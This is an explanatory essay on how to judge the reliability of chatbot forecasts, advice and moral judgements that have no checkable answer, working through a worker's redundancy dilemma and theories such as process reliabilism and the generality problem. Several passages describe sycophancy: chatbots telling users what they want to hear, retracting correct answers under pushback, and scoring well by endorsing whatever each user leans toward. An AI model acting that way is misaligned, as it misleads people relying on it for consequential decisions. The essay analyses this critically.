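# What reliability can mean for AI answers that cannot be checked against a known truth

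## Which questions have no answer to check against, and why is reliability unclear for them?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write replies. Researchers usually test how good the replies are by asking a model questions and counting how many of its answers match the correct ones. This works well for a maths problem or a medical exam. Researchers call the correct answer, which somebody has established independently, the ground truth.

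Many of the questions people ask AI systems have no ground truth at the time they read the reply, such as whether to change jobs, what will happen to house prices, or whether they were wrong to lie to a friend. People still want to know whether the system is reliable on these questions, but it is hard to say what calling it reliable would tell them.

Suppose Maria, a factory worker, describes her situation to an AI system and gets three answers: her plant has a 70% chance of closing within two years, she should take redundancy and retrain as a nurse, and she does not owe it to her ailing father to stay in town. The first answer is a forecast, the second is advice and the third is a moral judgement. A real AI system would probably give all three in one paragraph and in the same even tone. The advice also depends on the other two answers. It looks much weaker if the plant is safe, and weaker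 still if Maria has a duty to stay and the nursing course is in another city.

### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of American adults use chatbots. It also found that 20% of adults use them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users worldwide and lists "practical guidance" among the leading uses. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites OpenAI's global figure for that category, 28.8%. The category is broad, however, and in the Australian conversations that study analysed, about 80% of practical guidance was about work.

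Narrower definitions give smaller numbers. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker Anthropic, looked for conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives. It found about 38,000 among 639,000, or 6%. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The comparable share for ChatGPT may be higher. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. OpenAI itself has not published the 15% figure, so it deserves more caution than the Claude figure.

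Money is the topic with the most surveys, and they disagree. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports Gallup's finding that three-quarters of Americans sought financial guidance in the past year and that one in five of those used AI, or roughly 15% of adults. Few of them seem to trust it fully. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports that just 3% of adults in the same survey had "a great deal" of confidence in AI's expertise on money. In Britain, TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* cites a Lloyds Banking Group study that found 56% of adults using AI for money matters, while OneFamily's *One in four Gen Z using AI to make sense of money* (2026) puts the figure at 13%. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Lloyds counted anyone who used an AI tool for budgeting, saving or looking up information about money, while OneFamily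 counted people who used a chatbot to support a financial decision.

Nobody seems to have a good count of the moral questions people ask AI. The closest figure comes from a poll reported in NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026), in which 11% of AI users, or 6% of all American adults, had sought spiritual guidance from AI. Anthropic's classification has a category for ethics, but the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. Maria's would have been filed under careers, and her question about her father would not have been counted. Moral questions that people ask as part of practical ones are likely more common than these figures suggest.

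### Three ways for the answer to be missing

In two years, Maria will be able to check whether the plant closed, though there may be some argument about what counts as closed if the owner keeps one line running. But her redundancy offer will lapse long before then. Even once she knows the outcome, she still won't know whether 70% was the right number, because a closure is compatible with a forecast of 20%, 70% or 95%.

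With the advice, waiting does not help. Write Y(retrain) for how well Maria's life goes if she takes the redundancy and trains as a nurse, and Y(stay) for how well it goes if she keeps her job. If good advice is advice that leads to the better outcome, the advice was good when

Y(retrain) > Y(stay).

Maria will only ever observe one of the two outcomes. If she retrains and is happy on the ward, she still does not know what five more years at the factory would have been like. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. They can partly get around it by randomly assigning a large number of workers to retraining or no retraining and comparing the averages, which gives the average effect of retraining. But the average worker can gain even if a third of the workers end up worse off, and the trial cannot show whether Maria would be one of them. Another method is simulation,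 which *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) used for advice on saving and investing, but it relies on a model of how jobs and markets behave.

AI companies are in no better position. Anthropic has the transcripts, but its researchers concede that they cannot tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. The comparison also lacks a scale for Y. If Y means earnings, an accountant could calculate one side of the inequality, but if it means a life that goes well by Maria's own standards, even the path she takes is hard to score.

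The moral judgement is even harder to check, because nothing that happens later would settle it. If Maria leaves, a neighbour looks in on her father every day, and he thrives, she may still have had a duty to stay and been lucky. Nor would it prove she had a duty if he declined and died alone, because people can suffer badly without anyone having wronged them. Some moral theories do treat outcomes, or at least the outcomes one could have expected, as decisive. But whether to accept such a theory is part of the dispute, so it can't provide a neutral way to check the answer.

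### No truth, or no access to the truth

A question can lack an answer to check against either because nobody can find out the truth or because there is no truth to find. The number of people in Rome on the day Caesar died was either odd or even, but nobody will ever find out which. Shakespeare never gave Hamlet a blood type, so a question about it has no true answer.

How to classify Maria's question about her father depends on one's metaethics, that is, on what one thinks moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks of them, so Maria's question can have a correct answer just as the Roman one does. Many realists add that careful reflection gives people some access to these facts. But they have no agreed procedure for settling disputed cases, so on hard questions the correct answer isn't available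 to check against. Constructivists also believe in correct moral answers, but they think these are whatever people would arrive at through a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement. Nobody has carried out that procedure, so there is no result to check against.

Relativists hold that moral truth depends on the standards of a community or a person. This makes it easier to discover than on most other views, because one could ask people what their standards are. The difficulty is deciding whose standards count, since Maria's church, her siblings and her friends at the plant may all expect different things of a daughter.

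Other philosophers think there is no moral truth of the kind an answer key would need. Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, say that moral claims are meant to describe facts, but that no such facts exist, so the claims are false. On this view, "You owe it to your father to stay" is false and the AI's denial of it is true, but only because nobody owes anybody anything. If Maria took the denial to mean that she is permitted to leave, she would be accepting another moral claim, which would also be false. Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of describing anything. Early versions concluded that such sentences are neither true nor false. Later versions, such as Simon Blackburn's, allow people to call a moral claim true, but doing so mostly means endorsing it again, which doesn't give an evaluator an independent answer to check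 against.

Even a realist who thinks that cruelty for fun is wrong as a matter of fact can think that some conflicts between duties have no right answer, because the duties are too evenly balanced or the word "owe" is too vague. The distinction between a fact we cannot know and no fact at all also arises outside ethics. Some philosophers think there is a definite fact about Y(stay), Maria's life on the path she did not choose, that we can never learn. Others think that if the plant's fate was a matter of chance, there are only facts about what would have been more or less likely. A few reject the distinction altogether because they think it makes no sense to talk of a truth that nobody could ever verify.

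Alexander and Kling (2026) write in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that "accuracy is undefined" for questions such as whether a ballot measure is worth its cost. Later they describe their subject as answers that nobody can check against the truth. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first means that there is no true answer, while the second means only that nobody can check against one. The second claim is safer, and it is all they need, since the tests they borrow from surveys of what people would pay for things like cleaner rivers work without a known true value.

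If there is a truth about Maria's duty, the AI may be wrong about it, two advisers who disagree cannot both be right, and a system can sensibly be 70% confident. If there is no truth, it is unclear what the 70% would be a probability of, and a good answer has to be good for some reason other than being true. Philosophers will not settle the question before Maria's offer lapses, which is a reason to prefer standards she could use in either case, where such standards exist.

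### What "reliable" means

In ordinary use, a reliable thing is one with a high success rate. A reliable car starts on nearly every cold morning. As a formula,

reliability = number of successes ÷ number of attempts,

over some range of cases. Nobody can compute the top of that fraction without a success criterion, a statement of what an answer must achieve to count as a success. For exam questions the criterion is so obvious that people forget it is there. For advice it isn't obvious at all.

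In a made-up example, a hundred workers in Maria's position get the same advice she did and follow it. Five years later, 80 have qualified as nurses, 60 earn more than they did at the factory, and 45 say they would make the same choice again. The advice could be called 80%, 60% or 45% reliable, depending on which outcome counts as success. The share who did better than they would have done by staying might matter most, but it can't be calculated from the records. So "this AI gives reliable career advice" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the outcome. Anthropic's researchers faced the same problem. They could measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because they had decided what it looks like, but they listed open questions about what good AI guidance is.

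Users cannot easily learn from experience how reliable these answers are. People learn how far to trust a weather app by comparing its forecasts with the weather. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, warn that in many domains people may have no such feedback on an AI's advice.

Statisticians use the same word for something else, and the two senses are easy to mix up. In the theory of measurement a reliable instrument is one that repeats itself. The classical version of the theory splits each observed score X into two parts, X = T + E, where T is the average a person would get over endless repetitions and E is random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation between people that comes from T:

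reliability = Var(T) ÷ Var(X).

The theory calls T the "true score", which is misleading because T need not be true. Bathroom scales that add exactly three kilos to everyone's weight raise every T by three but change neither variance. If the scales are perfectly steady, their reliability is 1, the highest possible value, even though every reading is three kilos too high.

An AI system can be steady in the same way. If Maria asks about her plant twenty times in fresh chats and gets 70% each time, she has learned only that the answer is repeatable, since the system might give 70% for any factory whose workers sound worried. If the twenty replies ranged from 30% to 90%, the one she happened to read first would be partly luck, even if their average was an excellent estimate. Repeatability is therefore useful, but it doesn't show that an answer is correct. Alexander and Kling use "reliability"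 to mean whether an answer stays the same when the question is repeated. When they had Claude Haiku 4.5 advise a household with an income of $75,000 a year about a tax for cleaner water, it voted yes in all 600 draws, whether the tax was $20 a year or $3,000.

From here on, reliability means a success rate unless the text says otherwise, and what remains open is the success criterion. Six standards are on offer, some of which supply a criterion while others try to get by without one:

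1. An answer is reliable if the process that produced it tends to produce true answers, even if nobody can check this particular one.
2. A forecaster is reliable if its probabilities match the frequencies over many questions, so that about 70% of the events it rates at 70% happen.
3. Advice is reliable if it regularly serves the asker's own values in the asker's actual circumstances.
4. An answer is reliable if it agrees with what one person, or many people together, would conclude after reasoning with full information, impartiality and unlimited time.
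5. Answers are reliable to the extent that they change when they should and stay put when they should.
6. An AI system is reliable enough if using it leaves people better off than whatever they would actually have consulted or done without it.

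## Is an answer reliable if the process behind it usually gets things right?

Most people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works or checking the temperature some other way. If asked why, they would probably say that thermometers are usually right. Maria might trust the AI system for the same reason. She can't check its three answers, but perhaps it is enough that they came from a system that usually gets things right.

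The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, built a theory around this idea, which philosophers now call process reliabilism. He wanted to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation tend to produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and careful reasoning tend to produce justified ones. Goldman's explanation was that these processes differ in how often they lead to the truth:

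truth ratio = true beliefs produced ÷ all beliefs produced.

Goldman held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high proportion of true beliefs. He left vague how high the proportion must be but did not require 100%, so a justified belief can still be false. He also wanted a definition that avoided words like "evidence" and "justified", which would themselves need explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, he accepted "true" on the assumption that truth doesn't depend on what anyone has good reason to believe.

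Reasoning needs separate treatment because it starts from other beliefs. Someone can reason perfectly from false premises and reach a false conclusion, and it would be unfair to blame their reasoning for that. So Goldman required only conditional reliability from processes that start from beliefs, meaning that they mostly lead to true beliefs when the starting beliefs are true. The conclusion is then justified only if the starting beliefs were justified too. Processes that don't start from beliefs, such as seeing, have to be reliable without this condition.

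It is doubtful whether a chatbot believes anything, so the belief to assess is the one Maria forms when she reads the reply. The process that produces her belief begins with what she typed. Suppose she repeated a canteen rumour that the plant had lost its biggest customer. If the rumour is false, even a system that handles the information it is given well can give her a bad forecast. A test in which every question describes the situation accurately would not reveal this problem, because it measures only conditional reliability.

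### Extending the theory to computers

Goldman was writing about human minds. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied his theory to computer simulations, such as programs that work out how an epidemic would spread. A simulation runs through so many steps that no human could check them all, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. If justification required someone to check every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, a view they call computational reliabilism. Unlike Goldman, they add that a researcher who calls a method reliable must be able to give reasons for saying so. The next section covers whether ordinary users also need such reasons.

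Durán and Formanek list four places where the reasons can come from:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. In one comparison, two epidemic simulations with very different designs agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill.
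- The history of what has worked and what has failed in similar programs.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Maria could put her question to three chatbots from different companies, but if the companies trained their models on much the same text, the models may make the same mistakes. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than agreement between models that researchers had deliberately made different.

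*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and sorts the signs of reliability into three groups. Technical indicators include accuracy, error rates and how the developers collected and tested their data. Scientific indicators concern whether the concepts in the system fit what is known about the subject. Social indicators include public debate, replication, and whether the relevant communities accept or reject the results. For a system that gives career advice, the indicators would include how often it gets redundancy law right, whether employment counsellors would recognise the concept of a good career built into it, and whether outsiders can test it and publish its failures.

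Durán argues that accuracy is not enough. His main example is a system that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, and the system scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it on photos with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had picked up some real pattern in the original photos. Durán still calls the system unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that it had no information about.

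It is not obvious that a reliabilist can say this. If the system is right about 95% of the time, it has a high truth ratio, and on Goldman's theory nothing else matters. Durán doubts that the system would score as well on a larger and more varied set of faces. If that is the objection, his indicators are evidence about the truth ratio, and the theory is unchanged. But he also thinks that nobody could be justified in calling someone a criminal because of their facial features, however accurate the system was. That adds a requirement beyond accuracy, and someone who accepts it no longer thinks that justification depends only on how often a process succeeds. In what follows, the indicators serve as evidence about the truth ratio.

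### Which process produced Maria's advice?

Maria got her advice once, but only a type of process can have a success rate, and every event belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998) illustrate this with a man called Smith, who sees a maple tree near a house and comes to believe that it is a maple. This is an instance of seeing, of seeing something in daylight, and of identifying a tree by its leaves, and he may be right more often at some of these than at others. Reliabilists have to say which type counts before they can say whether Smith's belief is justified. This is called the generality problem. According to the online archive PhilArchive, it goes back to Goldman's own 1979 paper, and it is undecided whether any of the proposed solutions is satisfactory.

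To see what this means for Maria, suppose that someone could score career advice as right or wrong. The rates below are invented.

| Type of process | Success rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 90% | Highly reliable |
| This model on career questions | 68% | Better than chance, but often wrong |
| This model on career questions from people who have hinted at the answer they want | 50% | Too unreliable to act on |

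Maria had mentioned that she'd always wanted to be a nurse, so her advice belongs to all three types, and all three rates can be correct at once. If 40% of the people who ask about careers drop a hint and get good advice half the time, while the other 60% get good advice 80% of the time, the rate for career questions is

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%.

Both figures are accurate, so the company that makes the model could use the 90% figure to advertise it, and a critic could use the 50% figure to warn people against using it.

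Defining the process more broadly or more narrowly does not help. "Chatbot answers" includes spelling corrections and the capitals of countries, which have little to do with whether Maria should become a nurse. A very narrow process would be this model answering exactly this message at 9:14 on a Tuesday evening. If that has happened only once, its success rate is either 100% or 0%, and calling the process reliable just means that the answer was right.

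A solution would have to be a rule that picks one type in every case without first deciding which beliefs are justified and choosing the type to match. Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type is believing a particular thing on the basis of particular evidence. In Maria's case, this would be believing, on the basis of the reply on her screen, that she should retrain. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that the proposal fails and leads reliabilism to new wrong verdicts. One awkward case is a belief that could not have been false, such as a mathematical theorem. If the type includes the theorem itself, its success rate is 100% even for someone who believes it because of a horoscope.

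The proposal also works poorly when the model changes. AI companies keep releasing new versions and rewriting the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Maria could get the same reply, word for word, from two versions with very different success rates. Since her evidence would be the same, Comesaña's rule would put both cases in one type, whose success rate would be an average over versions that she cannot tell apart.

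James Beebe's 2004 proposal begins with all processes that perform the same task by the same procedure in the same kind of system. It then divides them by any factor F that changes the chance of success, that is, whenever

P(true | type and F) ≠ P(true | type).

Maria's hint passes this test because it lowers the rate from 68% to 50%, while her eye colour presumably doesn't. This seems right, and the same rule would separate versions and system prompts that differ in accuracy. But critics have shown that the rule either fails to pick a definite type or keeps dividing types until each contains only true beliefs or only false ones. If it keeps dividing them, calling a belief reliable again means only that it is true.

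Jack Lyons suggested in 2019 that the relevant type consists of the exact procedure that turned inputs into outputs, together with the settings that affected how it ran. These are hard to find out in human psychology, which was his subject, but engineers can record them for a language model. They know which version answered Maria, what the system prompt was and how much randomness the model used in choosing its words. It is less clear whether her hint was an input or a setting. It was part of her message, and if that makes it an input, her case belongs with career questions in general, at 68%. But it also affected how the model handled the rest of the message, and if that makes it a setting, the figure is 50%.

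Lyons's proposal deals with changing models by treating every new version or prompt as a new type. Nobody knows the success rate of a new type until they have tested it. To estimate a rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, an evaluator needs roughly

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 250

scored answers. Collecting 250 exam answers takes an afternoon, but it may take years to find out how career advice worked out. If the company changes the prompt every month, the results will always describe a type that is no longer in use.

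So none of the three proposals gives Maria a success rate for the system she is using today. Another approach is to look for stability across versions. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) say the signs of a reliable process include stable performance under updates, records of versions and telling users about changes. If the last six versions scored between 78% and 81% on the same kind of question, Maria can reasonably expect a similar score from the seventh, although a single update could break the pattern.

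Reliabilists sometimes respond that everyone has this problem. The philosopher Michael Bishop argues that some version of it affects every plausible theory of justification, because people who reflect on how reliable their own methods are must also choose a type. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that Bishop's examples don't create the problem for every theory. Even if Conee is right, Bishop's point holds for Maria in practice. If she gives the 90% figure as her reason for trusting the advice, she has chosen a type, and it is a poor choice. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest group that shares the features known to matter and still contains enough scored cases, which here would be the 50% group. But this rule depends on what data people happen to have collected, so it can't be what makes a belief justified on Goldman's theory.

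### Usually right, but easily wrong

Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, that a high success rate would not be enough even if everyone agreed on the type of process. He accepts that generative AI is very likely to give accurate information, but objects that its answers are unsafe, meaning that they could easily have been wrong.

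Pritchard asks the reader to imagine a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it nearly fails whenever someone pulls the cord. It is statistically reliable, but he thinks nobody should trust it. He says the same about a car that starts every morning, but only barely. He also considers a lottery. If you believe your ticket has lost because the odds of winning were so low, you are almost certainly right, but you don't know that it has lost. If a few balls had fallen differently, you would have been wrong. You do know once you have read the result in a respected newspaper, even though the chance of a misprint may well be higher than the chance of winning.

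Pritchard thinks generative AI resembles the parachute. The AI sometimes invents facts and even sources, and it usually retracts a claim at once when a user points out the error. He concludes that it is indifferent to the truth (he borrows the phrase "epistemic indifference" from Johan Fredrikzon) and produces true answers mainly because it imitates people who know things. He therefore thinks that trusting it can't give anyone knowledge, though people can still gain knowledge with its help if they have independent support for its answers.

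The parachute example is less convincing than it looks. A 1% failure rate is terrible for a parachute, and that alone explains why people wouldn't jump, without the idea of safety. Suppose instead that one parachute always opens late or only partly, but fails just once in a million jumps, while another opens smoothly but fails once in a thousand. If those figures were certain, most people would presumably choose the first. In real life they would refuse, because a parachute that barely opens is likely to fail soon, whatever its record. The near-failures matter because they are evidence about its future success rate.

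The lottery example is harder to dismiss, but it is about knowledge, which Maria may not need. She has to make a decision under uncertainty, and a forecast of 70% already implies that the plant may well stay open. It is hard to see why she should prefer an adviser that is right 70% of the time, and could not easily have been wrong in those cases, to one that is right 95% of the time but could easily have been wrong.

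Pritchard's argument also faces the generality problem. A belief is safe if the same way of forming it could not easily have led to a false one, so its safety depends on what counts as the same way. A chatbot that names Paris as the capital of France will probably do so however the user phrases the question, so it could not easily have been wrong. It could much more easily get a page reference in an obscure book wrong. Trusting AI about capital cities may therefore be safe even if trusting it on every topic is not.

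Some of his evidence is weaker than it seems. A chatbot that gives in whenever a user objects may withdraw correct answers as readily as wrong ones, so the retraction doesn't show that the original answer was fragile. He also mentions that tiny changes to an image can lead a system to describe it completely wrongly. But the 2019 study he cites was about image classifiers, and the researchers had searched for the harmful changes, so it doesn't show that such changes easily happen by accident.

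Reliabilists can also reply that Pritchard defines reliability too narrowly. Durán prefers to define it as a propensity, which depends on how a system would perform over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that never come up. For Maria, these would include other ways of wording her question. If small changes in wording often turned "retrain" into "stay", many of the answers would have to be wrong, because they contradict each other about the same situation. This fragility would lower the system's reliability on Durán's definition. The reply doesn't cover every case, since a lottery ticket has an overwhelming propensity to lose and people still don't know that theirs has lost. Pritchard notes that the philosopher Orestis Palermos thinks reliability can entail safety on some definitions, but Pritchard is sceptical.

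*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) answers a related objection by Paul Humphreys, who thinks that one sufficiently terrible error can be a reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if its success rate has barely changed. Durán proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is probably systematic, and one of the signs that people took for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. If it doesn't come back, it may have been bad luck, and the algorithm can still be called reliable. This would not satisfy Pritchard, because a chatbot that invents a different source on every run passes the test, and that is the sort of error Pritchard is worried about. The test is also of little use to Maria, because somebody must recognise the error before they can check whether it comes back.

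Pritchard's advice to find independent support is good even for people who reject his argument. Maria can look up the entry requirements for nursing courses and ask the union whether the plant has lost its biggest customer. But she has nowhere to check whether she owes it to her father to stay.

### When nobody can count the true answers

Safety and the truth ratio both require answers that are true or false. To calculate the ratio, somebody must also find out which are which. If evaluators can score only some of a model's answers, the overall rate is

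r = (1 − u) × r(checkable) + u × r(uncheckable),

where u is the share of answers that they can't score. Suppose that they can score 60% of the answers and find that 90% of those are right. Then the overall rate could be anything from 54%, if all the other answers are wrong, to 94%, if all of them are right. The score alone gives Maria no information about r(uncheckable), which is the rate she needs.

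We need a reason to think that a model does about as well on uncheckable questions as on checkable ones, because the difference between the two kinds of question may itself affect the success rate. Developers can reward correct answers when they train a model on maths problems, but for personal advice they often have to reward the answers that people prefer, which can encourage sycophancy. The text that models learn from also contains many correct answers to exam questions, but nobody has written down the correct answer to Maria's question. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes language models as reliably passing on information that people have already established. This description is probably too narrow for current models, which can also reason their way to answers that appear in no text. But to the extent that it is right, a high success rate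 on established facts is no reason to expect a high one on questions whose answers nobody has established.

An AI system's success rate in one place is weak evidence of how well it will do in another where practices differ, even if doctors in both places treat the same disease. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although many of the claims about it were reportedly exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors, though those doctors may not always have been right.

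People sometimes have good reasons to expect a process that works on cases they can check to work on cases they can't. Biologists trust microscopes to show things nobody can see any other way. They can test a microscope on objects whose shape they already know, and the laws of optics explain why the lenses should work the same way on objects they don't know. No comparable theory explains why a model that does well in exams should also do well at telling people whether to change careers.

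Without a theory, the best evidence would come from questions whose answers were once unknowable but are now known. Evaluators could give a model the information available five years ago about hundreds of factories, ask which would close, and check whether it is right as often as it is on ordinary factual questions. They would have to make sure that the model's training data did not mention the closures. A good result would support trusting the model about Maria's plant. The section on calibration covers how to score answers given as percentages.

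This approach applies only partly to the advice. The advice depends on the length of the course, nurses' pay and the size of the redundancy payment, all of which Maria can check. In Goldman's terms, checking them gives her justified inputs. She would still need to know that the step from these facts to "you should retrain" is conditionally reliable, and nobody can score that step.

With the moral judgement, philosophers disagree even about whether there is a success rate to estimate. Evaluators could ask a model questions such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, and count how often its answers match what nearly everyone believes. A moral realist might accept the result as a rough truth ratio, but the test covers only easy questions that people agree on, and they disagree about Maria's. An error theorist would say that the test measures only agreement. If no moral claim of this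 kind is true, the model has no success rate on hard moral questions.

The other option is to replace truth with a different success criterion, as computational reliabilists have partly done. In a footnote, Durán says that by "true" he means roughly "sufficiently adequate for the purposes at hand". Ferrario and colleagues ask whether a process usually gives results that are "epistemically adequate" for the task. For prediction tasks, they take this to mean mainly that the predictions are accurate, which again requires a known answer. They admit that such measures aren't available when someone has to make the decision. For advice and moral judgement, people would have to decide separately what "adequate" means.

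Replacing truth with "epistemically adequate" may make the account circular. Goldman wanted to explain justified belief without using any notion that needed the same kind of explanation. Truth met this condition, but "epistemically adequate" does not obviously meet it. If it means something like "good enough to believe", then a justified belief is one that comes from a process whose outputs are usually good enough to believe, which explains very little. Avoiding this circularity requires a definite criterion, such as whether workers say five years later that they would make the same choice again.

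Once evaluators have chosen what counts as success, the reliabilist's method works as before, because they can count successes of any kind. But reliabilism gives no guidance on which criterion to choose, and a bad choice can make a bad system look excellent. If success means that users are pleased with the reply, a chatbot might succeed 95% of the time by encouraging everyone who wants to retrain as a nurse to do so and everyone who is reluctant to retrain to stay in their current job.

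## Does the user need reasons of their own to rely on an AI?

Suppose that another factory worker, Elena, types the same message as Maria and gets an identical reply. For simplicity, suppose the reply says outright that the plant will close within two years. Both women believe it. But the chatbot's developer is testing a new version of its model on half its users, and the two replies came from different versions. On questions like this one, Maria's version is right 90% of the time and Elena's only 50%. Neither woman knows that there are two versions or has ever looked into how often the chatbot is right.

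If these are the right success rates to use, Goldman's theory implies that Maria's belief is justified and Elena's is not. This seems unfair to Elena, who did what Maria did and had the same information. It may also seem too generous to Maria, who got the better version by chance. Philosophers who react this way tend to be internalists about justification, while Goldman and his supporters are externalists.

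### Internalism and externalism

Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is internal to the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives two standard accounts of "internal". On the access version, whatever justifies a belief must be something the believer can discover by reflection. On the mentalist version, it must be one of her mental states, but she need not be able to bring it to mind. Suppose Maria is confident when she uses a chatbot because of a memory she can no longer recall, of an article that tested it carefully. A mentalist could count that memory as part of her justification, but an access internalist could not.

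Write I for everything internal to a person and J for everything she is justified in believing. Both versions imply that

if I(Maria) = I(Elena), then J(Maria) = J(Elena).

Externalists deny this. They think something outside the believer, such as the real success rate of her source, can make a difference, though they can accept that internal facts matter too.

Internalism alone doesn't settle whether both women are justified or neither is. That depends on how good their reasons are. Their reasons are that the reply sounded sensible, the chatbot has been useful for letters and recipes, and millions of people use it, but they have also heard that chatbots make things up. An internalist could reasonably think this evidence justifies believing a recipe but not believing that a plant will close.

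### Norman and Mr Truetemp

The best-known case against externalism comes from a 1980 paper by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. He imagines Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable on certain subjects under the conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or about whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no evidence about where the President is. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified because Norman has no reason to think it true. If BonJour is right, a belief isn't justified just because a reliable process produced it.

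Keith Lehrer offered a similar example in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A surgeon implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from, and he never checks them against a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and it is. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know this, since he has no idea that his thoughts about the temperature are reliable.

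Truetemp is like someone with an excellent AI system whose answers appear in his head. Maria is better off because she at least knows her belief came from a chatbot and can ask whether chatbots answer this kind of question well.

BonJour also described clairvoyants who have evidence against their beliefs, as Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, explains. It is easy to imagine a chatbot user in the position of each:

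- Samantha has evidence that the President is somewhere else. A worker might have just read that her plant has won a ten-year contract.
- Casper has tried to confirm his power many times and failed. A worker might have seen the chatbot's earlier predictions go wrong.
- Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody is clairvoyant. A worker's daughter might have shown her several studies in which chatbots predicted closures badly.

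An externalist can handle all three by adding that a belief isn't justified if the believer has good reasons to doubt it or its source. Norman has no such reasons, so his case is harder. But few chatbot users are in his position, since most have heard something about how chatbots go wrong.

### How externalists reply

Goldman included a condition of this kind in his 1979 paper. Roughly, a belief loses its justification if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. Maud, for example, could have listened to her friends. In 1986 Goldman suggested that even Norman's belief fails the test, because Norman could have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would have noticed some sign of it by now.

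A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes might only make Maria a little less confident. But suppose she has read that chatbots are bad at predicting closures, and she would drop her belief if she thought about that. Then her belief is unjustified, even though her version of the chatbot happens to be an exception. The condition that removes Maria's justification in this case can't give Elena any.

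BonJour objects to the condition with the case of Cecil, a historian who answers a question correctly through reliable research. Cecil also owns a crystal ball that is usually right about such questions, but this time it would have given the wrong answer. If he had consulted and believed it, he would have given up a true belief. Goldman's condition therefore seems to make his belief unjustified, although he had no reason to trust a crystal ball. Good AI systems could make such cases common. Maria might study the union's figures and correctly conclude that the plant is safe, while a reliable forecasting app she has never heard of would have wrongly predicted that it would close. It would be odd if the app's existence made her belief unjustified. A better condition would probably mention the evidence she has or should have looked for, which would move the theory closer to internalism.

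Other externalists accept that beliefs like Norman's can be justified. Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who has dinner with a friend's family. The friend's father is polite and generous, but she comes away convinced that he is racist, without being able to say why. He is in fact racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and is justified in believing it. If so, people don't always need reasons they can state.

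Robert Fogelin makes a similar point with a more ordinary example. People can tell without looking whether their legs are apart, although most know nothing about the sense they are using and have never reflected on its reliability. Nobody thinks them irresponsible for that. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo likewise argues that BonJour's case rests on a highly questionable view of what rationality and responsibility require. These replies are convincing about the senses, but less so about chatbots. Someone with a faulty sense of where their legs are would soon fall over, but Maria could follow a chatbot's bad moral advice for years without anything alerting her.

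Another reply is that BonJour's example only shows how people judge whether a belief is justified. On this account, people keep mental lists of processes they approve and disapprove of, and clairvoyance resembles things on the disapproved list. Chatbots would then be an awkward case, because a colleague who thinks of them as encyclopaedias would call Maria's belief justified, while one who thinks of them as fortune-tellers would not.

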